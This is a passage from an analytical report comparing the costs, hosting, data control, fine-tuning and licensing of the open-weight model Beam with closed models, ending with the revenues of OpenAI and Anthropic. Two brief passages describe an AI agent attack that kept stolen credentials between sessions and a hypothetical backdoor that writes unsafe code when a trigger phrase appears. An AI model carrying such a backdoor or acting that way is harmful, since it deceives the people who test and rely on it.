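The gap matters least for short tasks with a clear answer, such as sorting customers' messages by subject, copying figures from invoices into a table, or summarising a meeting. The check for a missing clause in a loan agreement is also this kind of task, since it involves one document and one question, and a lawyer can confirm the answer in a minute. A model at the level of GLM-5.2 may do this about as well as the newest closed models. The bank can test this by running Beam and the model it uses now on a few hundred agreements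 that its lawyers have already checked, and counting each model's mistakes.

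## What a task costs on Beam and on a paid API

When Olson called Beam a cheaper alternative in October, the model had no price. By 30 November, Together AI's *Pricing* listed hosted Beam at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. That is a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their best models, but it is no lower than OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family. How much a business would save with Beam therefore depends on which closed model it uses now and how often Beam fails, because a failure can cost far more than the tokens.

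### From the price of a token to the cost of a finished task

The cost of one attempt at a task is:

cost per attempt = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per attempt. Marshall compares two models that fix the same bug. The first uses 30,000 tokens at $1 per million, which comes to 3 cents. The second charges twice as much per token but uses only 10,000 tokens, which comes to 2 cents. Buyers are nevertheless paying more attention to the price per token. In VentureBeat's monthly survey, 23% of respondents in September named it as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August.

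The bank's loan check takes 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. At Together AI's prices, the check costs about 1.3 cents on Beam, with 0.8 cents for the input and about 0.5 cents for the output. The same check costs 8 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some attempts fail. If the bank notices each failure and runs the task again, a model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, attempts on average:

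cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Beam's 1.3 cents then become 1.6. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it is too kind to models that repeat their mistakes.

Most failures also take up somebody's time, which the full calculation has to include:

full cost = (cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure) ÷ success rate

In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) applied this formula to a job with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. He set the cost of a failure at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. Each attempt cost 60 cents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But Rolfes assumed that Opus succeeded 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, so a completed job cost $2.56 on Opus and $5.83 on Muse Spark.

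The result depends heavily on the two success rates, which Rolfes did not measure. He calculates that Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. His conclusion is less sensitive to the $17 cost of a failure. If Opus's success rate is 15 percentage points higher, Opus is the better purchase whenever a failure costs more than $2.24. If it is five points higher, the threshold is $7.93.

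Rolfes's job would cost 3.8 cents per attempt on hosted Beam and $1.20 on GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's September price. Suppose Astra succeeds 90% of the time and a failure again costs $17. A completed job on Astra then costs $3.22, and Beam has to succeed about 84% of the time to match that. At that failure cost, a price 31 times lower makes up for only about six percentage points of reliability. If a failure costs a dollar or two, Beam can be much less reliable than Astra and still cost less per completed job. At a 75% success rate, Beam would cost less as long as a failure cost under about $5.80.

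Cheaper tokens save little when a person has to check every result. If a lawyer spends one minute confirming each loan check, at $90 an hour, the review costs $1.50. Moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to Beam would then lower the bank's cost per agreement from $1.58 to $1.51, or about 4%, even if Beam made no more mistakes than Sol.

### Token prices in late 2026

The table compares the cost of the loan check and a fifty-step agent job, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens. The agent job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the agent. Each step also resends all the earlier text, so the job uses 2.95 million input tokens in total. Of these, 96% qualify for the lower price of cached input, which is text that the seller has recently processed.

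| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Loan check | Fifty-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 0.9 cents | 11 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (hosted) | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 1.1 cents | 8 cents |
| Beam (hosted) | $0.40 | $0.04 | $1.20 | 1.3 cents | 19 cents |
| GLM-5.2 (hosted) | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | 4.6 cents | $1.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (hosted) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 8 cents | $1.03 |
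| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 40 cents | $5.17 |

Prices are per million tokens. Prices for the hosted models are Together AI's as of 30 November, and those for Luna and Astra are from OpenAI's *Pricing* as of 21 September. The cost of the long job excludes OpenAI's small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

Anthropic's prices are between Luna's and Astra's. Opus 4.8 cost $5 for input and $25 for output in July, according to Rolfes. At those prices, the loan check costs 20 cents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a promotional launch price of $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's.

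At these prices, Beam would save a business a great deal on work it now sends to Astra or Opus, but nothing on work that Luna can do. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% between July, when it was $1 for input and $6 for output, and September. For jobs that can wait, OpenAI offers a batch service at half price, which brings the loan check on Luna down to about 0.4 cents.

Luna scored about as well as GLM-5.2 in August, and Reflection claims that Beam performs at the same level. If both comparisons hold, a business that wants to spend less than it does on Astra can get a model similar to Beam, at a similar price, without leaving OpenAI. OpenAI would keep the customer but earn less than a cent from a check that used to bring in 40 cents. Beam therefore does the work at a lower cost than the expensive closed models, but not every closed model.

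DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also hard for Beam to beat on price. The loan check costs nearly the same on both, but DeepSeek's cached input costs less than a sixth as much as Beam's, so the fifty-step job costs 8 cents on DeepSeek and 19 on Beam. DeepSeek also completed more of the tasks on DeepSWE, the software engineering test, at 74% against 44%. With those success rates and equal token use, each completed job would cost 11 cents on DeepSeek and 42 on Beam, before counting anyone's time. These sums are small for a bank, but a company that sells a coding agent may run millions of such jobs.

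Beam could narrow that gap by using fewer tokens, and taking fewer steps would save more than writing less at each step. Output accounts for only 3 of the 19 cents. If Beam wrote half as much at each of the fifty steps, the job would still cost between 15 and 16 cents. If it finished in 25 steps, the cost would fall to 7 cents, because the agent would avoid the later steps, when the record is longest. At a 44% success rate, that works out to 16 cents per completed job, still more than DeepSeek's 11.

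### Reflection's claim of three to four times less computation

The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam needs three to four times less inference compute than "many models of its class", but doesn't name those models in that claim. Press reports at launch gave the same ratio for Beam against other Western open models and against GLM-5.2.

According to Marshall, Reflection estimates computation per token from the number of active parameters. Multiplying that by the number of tokens a model generates, which Reflection's chart shows, gives a rough figure for a whole task:

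computation per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

Beam can use both less computation per token and fewer tokens per task than its rivals. Muse Spark Open, for example, needs about 1.8 times as much computation per token. It would use three to four times as much computation as Beam on a task if it also wrote about 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length before answering.

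But the calculation covers only the tokens a model writes, and five sixths of the tokens in the loan check are input. Suppose a rival has as many active parameters as Beam and writes 8,000 tokens where Beam writes 4,000. By the formula, it needs twice the computation. With the agreement's 20,000 tokens included, it processes 28,000 tokens to Beam's 24,000, only 17% more. Beam's brevity therefore helps most with short questions that need long reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and much less with long documents.

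Counting parameters also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, so it can be considerable in a long agent job. The estimate also excludes the time chips spend fetching weights from memory, exchanging data with each other or sitting idle, which a host has to pay for too. It applies to each attempt at a task, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

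Customers pay for tokens rather than computation, so Together AI's prices provide another test. GLM-5.2 costs 3.5 times as much as Beam for input and 3.7 times as much for output. These figures happen to match Reflection's ratio, but they compare prices per token, before any saving from shorter answers. If Beam also wrote half as many tokens as GLM-5.2, its output would cost about a seventh as much per task. According to Marshall's October headline, Reflection wanted to undercut Chinese models with "fewer tokens, not cheaper tokens", but Beam's tokens are also cheaper than GLM-5.2's.

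Prices don't follow computation closely, though. At Together AI, Muse Spark Open's output costs 3.5 times as much as Beam's, about double what you would expect from the difference in computation. Muse Spark Open's weights take up more memory, and the agreement Meta requires from large hosts may also add to the price.

Customers can compare Beam with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only on price and results, not on computation, because neither company publishes how many active parameters its models have.

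### The hardware that Beam needs

A business that runs Beam itself needs at least enough chips to hold the weights in memory. The figure of 500 gigabytes given earlier is for 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. The weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, which developers normally use in training, and 250 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Real files are usually somewhat larger, because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision and store extra numbers for converting the compressed weights back. Willison gives the size of a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters as 167 gigabytes, or 4.4 bits per parameter. A model card at FriendliAI, a hosting company, lists the 4-bit weights of a 555-billion-parameter model at 320 gigabytes, or 4.6 bits per parameter. At those ratios, the 4-bit version of Beam would take up 275 to 290 gigabytes.

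The server also needs memory for each request. It stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new token. Long documents and many simultaneous users increase the memory needed. Spheron, which rents out chips, recommends eight H100s or four H200s for the 8-bit version of Arcee's Trinity, although its 398 billion parameters alone would fit on five H100s. Lambda, which also rents out chips, says that Trinity without compression needs a whole server of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

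The table gives four workable set-ups for Beam. The monthly rents are based on Together AI's hourly rates per chip for a reservation of 31 to 90 days, at 730 hours a month.

| Version of Beam | Weights | Chips | Total memory | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,000 GB | 8 B200 | 1,440 GB | $46,700 |
| 8-bit | 500 GB | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | $24,200 |
| 8-bit | 500 GB | 8 H100 | 640 GB | $20,100 |
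| 4-bit | 275–290 GB | 4 B200 | 720 GB | $23,300 |

The eight H100s cost least but leave less than 140 gigabytes for work in progress. For about $4,000 more a month, eight H200s leave more than 600 gigabytes, so they can handle many more requests at once. The 4-bit version needs only half the B200s in a full server, but a bank that already owns H100s may not be able to use it. Reflection's version uses the NVFP4 format, and according to the model card at FriendliAI, another model in this format does not run on H100s.

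Reflection's ready-made settings make Beam easier to install, and Deutscher reports that the company also supplied code that saves time by combining several calculations into one step. Someone still has to keep the server running, install security updates and test each new version before the bank relies on it.

### Why a busy server costs less per task

To write a token, a server has to fetch the necessary weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a single request, the 8-bit version of Beam needs about 23 gigabytes of weights per token. If the server handles 200 requests together, their tokens go to different experts, so each pass through the model uses nearly all 501 gigabytes. That is 21 times as much data for 200 times as many tokens, so the data fetched per token falls to about a ninth.

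This is called batching, and it explains much of a hosting company's advantage over a single bank. A host can combine requests from customers in different industries and time zones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. A bank that checks a million loan agreements a month uses 24 billion tokens a month. That is 0.8 billion a day, or about one fifty-thousandth of Fireworks' volume.

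A server with few requests can make up some of the difference with speculative decoding. Reflection released a small 1.93-billion-parameter drafter model along with Beam. The drafter predicts the next few tokens, and Beam checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first wrong one, so a single pass can produce several tokens. The method helps most when the chips would otherwise be waiting for memory, and less when a large batch already keeps them busy.

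By a rough calculation, a server of eight H200s running without a pause could complete about 5 million loan checks a month, at 4,000 tokens each. Together the chips can read about 38 terabytes a second from memory, enough to go through Beam's 8-bit weights 77 times a second. The estimate assumes that they manage half that rate, because they also have to read the agreements and exchange data, and that 200 requests run at once. The server then writes about 7,700 tokens a second. The estimate also assumes that 3 gigabytes of working memory are enough for each agreement. If they are not, the batch has to be smaller and the total falls.

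Few businesses have that kind of steady demand. If the bank's staff need answers only at work, eight hours a day on 22 days a month, the server is useful for 176 of the month's 730 hours. It can run only about 1.2 million checks in that time, but the rent for a reserved server stays the same. The bank also needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, or employees will wait in a queue. If it cannot tolerate an outage, it needs a second server.

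Some work can wait until night. A bank that wants to check ten years of old agreements can do it whenever its chips are free, which would bring its server much closer to full use. But the bank could also send that work to OpenAI's batch service at half price, which offsets part of what it gains by using its own server more fully.

Hosts with low prices are not necessarily selling at a loss. Rolfes estimated that running a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens and concluded that sellers charging less were subsidising their customers. That estimate is hard to apply to a model as small as Beam. At Together AI's prices, 5 million loan checks would bring in about $64,000, while the server rents for $24,200. By this rough estimate, a host paying that rent could cover it by using about 38% of the server's capacity, though it would also have to pay for staff and other expenses.

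### When self-hosting breaks even

The break-even volume is the number of tasks at which self-hosting costs the same as buying tokens:

break-even tasks per month = monthly fixed cost ÷ price avoided per task

In a hypothetical example, self-hosting costs a company $60,000 a month, which could pay for one reserved server with eight H200s and two engineers at $18,000 a month each, including benefits and other overheads. If the company now pays 30 cents per task for a closed API, self-hosting breaks even at 200,000 tasks a month. If it could buy the same work for 6 cents from a provider hosting an open model, self-hosting breaks even only at 1,000,000. For tasks the size of the loan check, the server could easily handle a million a month if they arrived evenly, one every 2.6 seconds, but it would have little capacity to spare if they all came during office hours.

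With the prices from late 2026, self-hosting is considerably harder to justify. The fixed cost in this table is again $60,000.

| What the bank uses otherwise | Price per loan check | Break-even checks per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 cents | 150,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 cents | 750,000 |
| Hosted Beam | 1.28 cents | 4.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.88 cents | 6.8 million |

Most of what a bank saves by moving from Astra to its own server comes from choosing a cheaper model, and it could get that saving from hosted Beam without renting chips. At 150,000 checks a month, Astra costs $60,000 and hosted Beam $1,920. A bank that compares its own server only with Astra will count this saving as a benefit of self-hosting and conclude that the server pays for itself quickly.

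One server breaks even with hosted Beam at 4.7 million checks, close to its estimated limit of 5 million, so it would have to run almost nonstop. Breaking even with Luna would take more checks than one server can handle.

Larger volumes help only if the additional servers are also busy. Each extra server costs $24,200 a month to rent. If it runs around the clock, it replaces about $64,000 worth of hosted Beam, so a company with several fully used servers could save a good deal. A server used only in office hours replaces about $15,500 worth, so the bank would lose money on each one it added.

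The bank could instead rent servers by the hour. Together AI charges $5.99 an hour for an H200 without a reservation, so a server with eight of them would cost about $8,400 for the 176 office hours in a month. The bank would save about $7,100 a month on each fully used server, if one is available every morning. It would need about five such servers, and six million checks a month, before the savings paid for two engineers.

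Hosting Beam could cost far less than an extra $60,000 a month for a business that already owns suitable chips or employs people who run such systems, and the break-even volume would fall in proportion. A company that uses an existing team and pays only for one reserved server breaks even with hosted Beam at about 1.9 million checks a month. The server can handle that volume only if it keeps working into the night, after the office closes.

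## Data control, customisation and American origin

A bank that already uses GPT-5.6 Luna would save nothing on tokens by moving to Beam. It might still move to keep control of the customers' financial details in its loan agreements, to customise a model using the thousands of agreements its lawyers have checked by hand, or to satisfy regulators who may ask where its software comes from. How much business OpenAI and Anthropic lose for these reasons depends on how well they can meet the same needs.

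### What a closed seller can keep

A model can't check a loan agreement without reading it, so the text has to reach the seller's computers in readable form. The contract governs what the seller does with it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and these can include prompts and answers. Since March 2023, it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer agreed.

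Customers need approval for "zero data retention" (ZDR), a stricter arrangement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated systems still screen each request, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. Its servers may also hold an encrypted form of recently processed text for up to 24 hours so that the model can reuse it.

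ZDR does not cover several API features, including uploaded files, saved conversations, batch jobs and fine-tuning. OpenAI stores batch data until the customer deletes it, so a bank that insists on ZDR cannot use the half-price batch service. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR for a particular model, after written notice, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

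ZDR covers the content of requests, but the seller can still count them. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) reports that some executives fear their trade secrets will leak to competitors, or that OpenAI and Anthropic will build competing products. Even with ZDR, a seller could learn from usage figures alone that contract checking is a growing market.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

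On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered these models, so a bank could not avoid it by buying through Amazon. The rule also changed the terms for organisations that already had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's less capable models stayed under the old terms.

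Anthropic wanted the logs because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an attack may look harmless on its own.

Many customers were angry. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini, on condition of anonymity, that companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Palantir's, Alex Karp, warned businesses that they risked losing their know-how to the AI companies. Nadella argued that customers give these companies their knowledge as well as their money. Microsoft gains if customers choose its models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business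 customers' data.

The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reports that large firms doing sensitive work began to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or stop their use of the models. This is good evidence that worries about data can cost a seller of closed models money even when its model is better. But Nvidia is an unusual customer, since it makes open models and has invested in Reflection.

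OpenAI and Anthropic responded with similar systems, Private Safety Processing (announced on 19 August) and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (announced on 1 September). Both let the customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search the logs for patterns of misuse, and no one at either company reads them. If OpenAI's system finds something, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer's security team.

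| Arrangement | Where the text is kept after the answer | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default terms | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | The bank and OpenAI |
| ZDR | Only in the bank's own records, with the exceptions above | The bank |
| ZDR with customer-held logs | The bank's cloud storage | The bank and automated monitoring systems |
| Self-hosting | Wherever the bank chooses | The bank |

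Anthropic also restored ZDR for eligible customers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). The 30-day rule had applied to them for twelve weeks and ended about five weeks before Reflection unveiled Beam. The new system was in public beta by late November. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. The closed sellers had therefore dealt with much of the complaint before Beam arrived.

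### What self-hosting changes

If the bank runs Beam on its own servers, it doesn't need a seller's approval, and it doesn't have to check which features keep data or worry that the terms will change with the next model, as Anthropic's did in June. Laskin made a broader version of this argument at the launch, where Constantin quotes him as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open."

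A hosted version of Beam offers much less control. The hosting company's computers have to process the loan agreements just as OpenAI's would, so the bank has to examine the host's data retention terms too. For complete control, the bank has to run Beam on its own or rented servers, which usually means giving up the hosted version's low price.

Self-hosting also gives the bank more to do. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the cybersecurity company Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility." If a thief uses an employee's password to make the model help with fraud, only the bank's own monitoring can catch it. A bank that already stores its documents with Amazon may find customer-held logs the easier way to satisfy a regulator.

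### How fine-tuning works

The claim that a weaker model with good company data can rival the best systems depends on customisation. Suppose the bank has 5,000 old loan agreements, and its lawyers have recorded whether each one is missing a clause. Fine-tuning Beam on them would take five steps.

1. The bank turns each agreement and the lawyers' finding into an example, with the text as the question and the finding as the correct answer.
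2. It sets aside 500 examples for testing and does not train on them.
3. Beam reads a training example and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer. The training software calculates the loss, which is high when those probabilities are low.
4. The software changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next examples.
5. The bank tests the new version on the 500 agreements, next to the original Beam and the closed model it uses now.

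The usual loss is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct token)

If Beam gives a correct token a probability of 60%, that token's loss is 0.51. At 95%, it is 0.05.

Training all of Beam's weights this way would need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 8 terabytes in total. That is about seven times the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Most companies would probably use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

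new weights = original weights + B × A

For a table of 6,000 by 6,000 weights, B could have 6,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 6,000 columns. The software then trains 192,000 numbers, about 0.5% of the 36 million in the full table. The bank can also keep separate additions for loan agreements and customer complaints, and use both with the same copy of Beam.

A small improvement can be enough. In the earlier example, where each error cost $10, the closed model was the better purchase because it got 98% of the agreements right and the open model got 96%. The two would break even if fine-tuning raised the open model's accuracy to 97.5%. That would mean only seven or eight fewer errors on 500 test agreements, which could be chance, so the bank would need to test on several thousand before relying on the improvement.

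### Whether company data can make up for a weaker model

Olson did not say when company data makes up for a weaker model, but earlier research gives some idea. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning services, trained ten small open models on each of 31 tasks. The fine-tuned models scored 34 points higher on average than the originals and 10 points higher than GPT-4, then one of the best closed models. GPT-4 still scored higher on a few broader tasks, including writing Python code.

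Fine-tuning therefore helped most with narrow tasks, where the model could learn from examples what a correct answer looks like. Checking for a missing clause is a much narrower task than programming.

Even a large private archive may not be enough. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. That is a much bigger investment than fine-tuning, yet *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was much better than BloombergGPT at answering numerical questions about companies' financial reports. But a small model trained only to pick out names in financial agreements beat GPT-4 at that task.

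These studies are old, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since. A fine-tuned Beam would have to compete with GPT-6 Astra, which may already do the narrow tasks so well that little is left to gain. The bank also has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests whenever it moves to a newer open model, while an OpenAI customer can often switch to a better model by changing the model name in its software.

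Companies want customised models. Before Arcee trained Trinity, its business was adapting other developers' models for clients such as the South Korean telephone company SK Telecom, according to Data Phoenix. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had released their own variants of Chinese open models. Cursor sells a product built around AI and has a lot of data on how programmers use it, so it has more to gain from its own model than most banks do.

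Closed sellers offer customisation too. OpenAI can fine-tune some of its models on a customer's examples, but it keeps the weights, and the customer can use the fine-tuned model only through OpenAI. It also stores the training examples until the customer deletes them, and neither ZDR nor Private Safety Processing covers fine-tuning. A bank that needs ZDR for its loan agreements therefore can't fine-tune an OpenAI model on those agreements, though it could fine-tune Beam on its own servers. Anthropic has offered less. In 2024 it let customers fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock.

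Instead of fine-tuning, a customer can include its own instructions and a few solved examples in each request. On GPT-6.1 Sol, 10,000 tokens of this would add at most 2 cents to the 8-cent loan check, and less with the discount for repeated text. The bank could try this in an afternoon. If it reduces the closed model's errors enough, the bank has no reason to build a customised Beam.

### The AI factory

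Reflection hopes to sell more than a model. Olson describes an AI factory in which the customer brings its own data and arranges the computing power, and Reflection provides the models. The company also lists software for customising and running agents, and "solutions" that connect the system to the customer's work. It describes the factory as the physical and operational infrastructure on which the software runs. Who pays for the chips and who operates them probably varies by agreement.

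The first announced partner is Shinsegae, a South Korean retail group. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Reflection AI News & Updates* describes a 250-megawatt AI factory in South Korea with Nvidia chips and the support of the American and South Korean governments. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 125,000 chips, twelve times as many as Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning. A retailer would hardly need that many for itself, and the partners plan a "sovereign AI cloud", a service that keeps data and computing under national control, so the project would also compete for other South Korean customers.

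Distill Intelligence puts the cost of the data centre at $6.7 billion, but that is not what Shinsegae will pay Reflection. Much of it would presumably go to Nvidia and the builders. Forlini's launch article gives prices for only two agreements, $6.3 billion with SpaceX and $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. Reflection is buying computing power in both, so the prices show how much it has committed to spend, not how much demand there is for Beam.

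### Why American origin matters

A company can use a Chinese open model without sending data to China. Together AI, an American company, hosts models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and a bank can also run them on its own servers. When the weights are on American computers, the Chinese developer does not receive the bank's data, such as its loan agreements.

The harder problem is that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. A developer could train a model to write safe code except when a request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase, and reading the model's hundreds of billions of weights would not reveal it. An American model could have the same flaw, but the bank could at least sue its developer, and American authorities could investigate.

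Buyers may also worry that the government will ban Chinese models they have come to depend on. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees said in a report that American companies' growing use of these models was a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

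The chairs cannot impose such a ban by themselves, but a company with federal contracts might now prefer Beam to a better Chinese model, because having to replace the Chinese model later could cost more than using it saves today. Data Phoenix reports that clients' concerns about Chinese models were one reason Arcee trained its own, so some buyers had these concerns well before the House report.

In May 2026 Reflection also formed partnerships to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, according to Forlini, who gives no price for either. A government department may want to run a model on a network with no internet connection. With Beam's weights, it can do so without the developer's continued help. A seller of closed models can also install its model on such a network, but only if it and the department agree on terms.

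### Beam's licence and Meta's

Beam and Muse Spark Open, Meta's larger model, are both American, but their licences differ. Under Beam's Apache 2.0 licence, a company that modifies the model can keep its changes secret. Reflection cannot revoke the licence for weights it has already released, though it could choose stricter terms for its next model. The licence comes without a warranty, so a bank that wants someone to answer for failures has to buy a support contract.

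A bank that uses the model to check its own loan agreements would not need a separate agreement with Meta, because it sells no access to the model. If the bank built a chatbot for its customers, the chatbot would have to display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", according to Marshall. A software company that sells contract checks to many banks would need a lawyer to decide whether that counts as selling access.

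The requirement matters more for hosting companies. A large host needs Meta's consent, so Meta can influence who sells its model and on what terms. Any host can offer Beam, so customers can switch hosts if theirs raises its price or closes.

But other American models also use the Apache 2.0 licence. Arcee uses it for Trinity, and Meta uses it for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August, according to Hugging Face (2026). A company that wanted an American model with few legal restrictions already had some choice before October.

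### Which of these buyers would have paid OpenAI or Anthropic

The large American banks probably would have. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with the help of more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo welcomed the result because "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. Still, banks that had decided against closed models would have had little reason to take part. If the banks that did take part move work to Beam, Anthropic may lose significant income, but it has removed one of their main reasons to move.

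It is harder to judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic would lose business from the hedge funds that Olson described as eager to build private systems. A fund that would never have sent its trading strategies to OpenAI brings Reflection new business without taking any from OpenAI. But if the same fund also switches from ChatGPT or Claude to Beam for summarising meetings and writing code, OpenAI or Anthropic loses business.

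The government has been willing to use closed models. The Pentagon relied on Claude until about the start of October, and in August 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic planned to offer its products to the federal government for as little as $1. The price suggests that Anthropic cared more about winning the customer than about immediate income. Because Anthropic is now blacklisted by the Pentagon, any work the Pentagon gives to Reflection is more likely to take business from OpenAI or another approved supplier.

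OpenAI and Anthropic lose no revenue when a company replaces a Chinese open model with Beam. A ban on Chinese models could even help them, since some companies using those models would have to find a replacement. Beam would then limit how much of that business OpenAI and Anthropic could win back.

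## How much business spending has moved to open models

Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, each nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. Open models were already processing huge numbers of tokens, but they cost so little per token that their share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. The quarter ended five days before Reflection unveiled Beam, so these results can only reflect competition from earlier open models.

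### What businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic published its finances in October, as companies must before selling shares to the American public, and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It divides its revenue into subscriptions and consumption fees, which depend on how much a customer uses. Consumption fees were $26.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, or 79% of revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. They were $13.1 billion in the first half, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so third-quarter fees were about $13.2 billion, roughly as much as in the previous two quarters combined.

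Consumption fees are the closest published figure to Anthropic's API revenue, but they probably also include some use of the Claude app. A company on the self-service enterprise plan pays $20 a month per employee, plus API rates for whatever its employees use. A lawyer working in the app would add to consumption fees without anyone writing software that calls the API.

OpenAI publishes less. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Yahoo Finance in November that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now brought in about half of the total, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng. These figures imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and they fit the overall growth of nearly 50% in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). However, they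 conflict with CNBC's report from August that businesses already brought in more revenue than individuals.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Closest figure to API revenue | $13.2 billion in consumption fees | $5 billion from businesses, including subscriptions |
| Other revenue | $3.7 billion from subscriptions | $5 billion from consumers |

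Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer spends $1 on tokens through a partner, Anthropic reports the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's share as a cost, while OpenAI reports only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If customers spent $3 billion on each company's models this way, Anthropic would report $3 billion in revenue and OpenAI $600 million. Comparing the reported totals therefore overstates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

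Anthropic depends heavily on its five largest customers, which brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, though none exceeded 10%. In the third quarter they accounted for 21%, or about $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $700 million each. If a customer of that size moved half of its work to open models, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its revenue.

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, while Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and must pay much of that regardless of how much its customers use. Losing a sale therefore saves Anthropic little money in the short run.

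The filing warns investors that Anthropic may have to lower its token prices. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing also warns that tighter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. Chinese open models could cause both problems, but neither warning is specific to them. OpenAI's price cuts also put pressure on Anthropic, and a Chinese company can grow quickly with a closed model.

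### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

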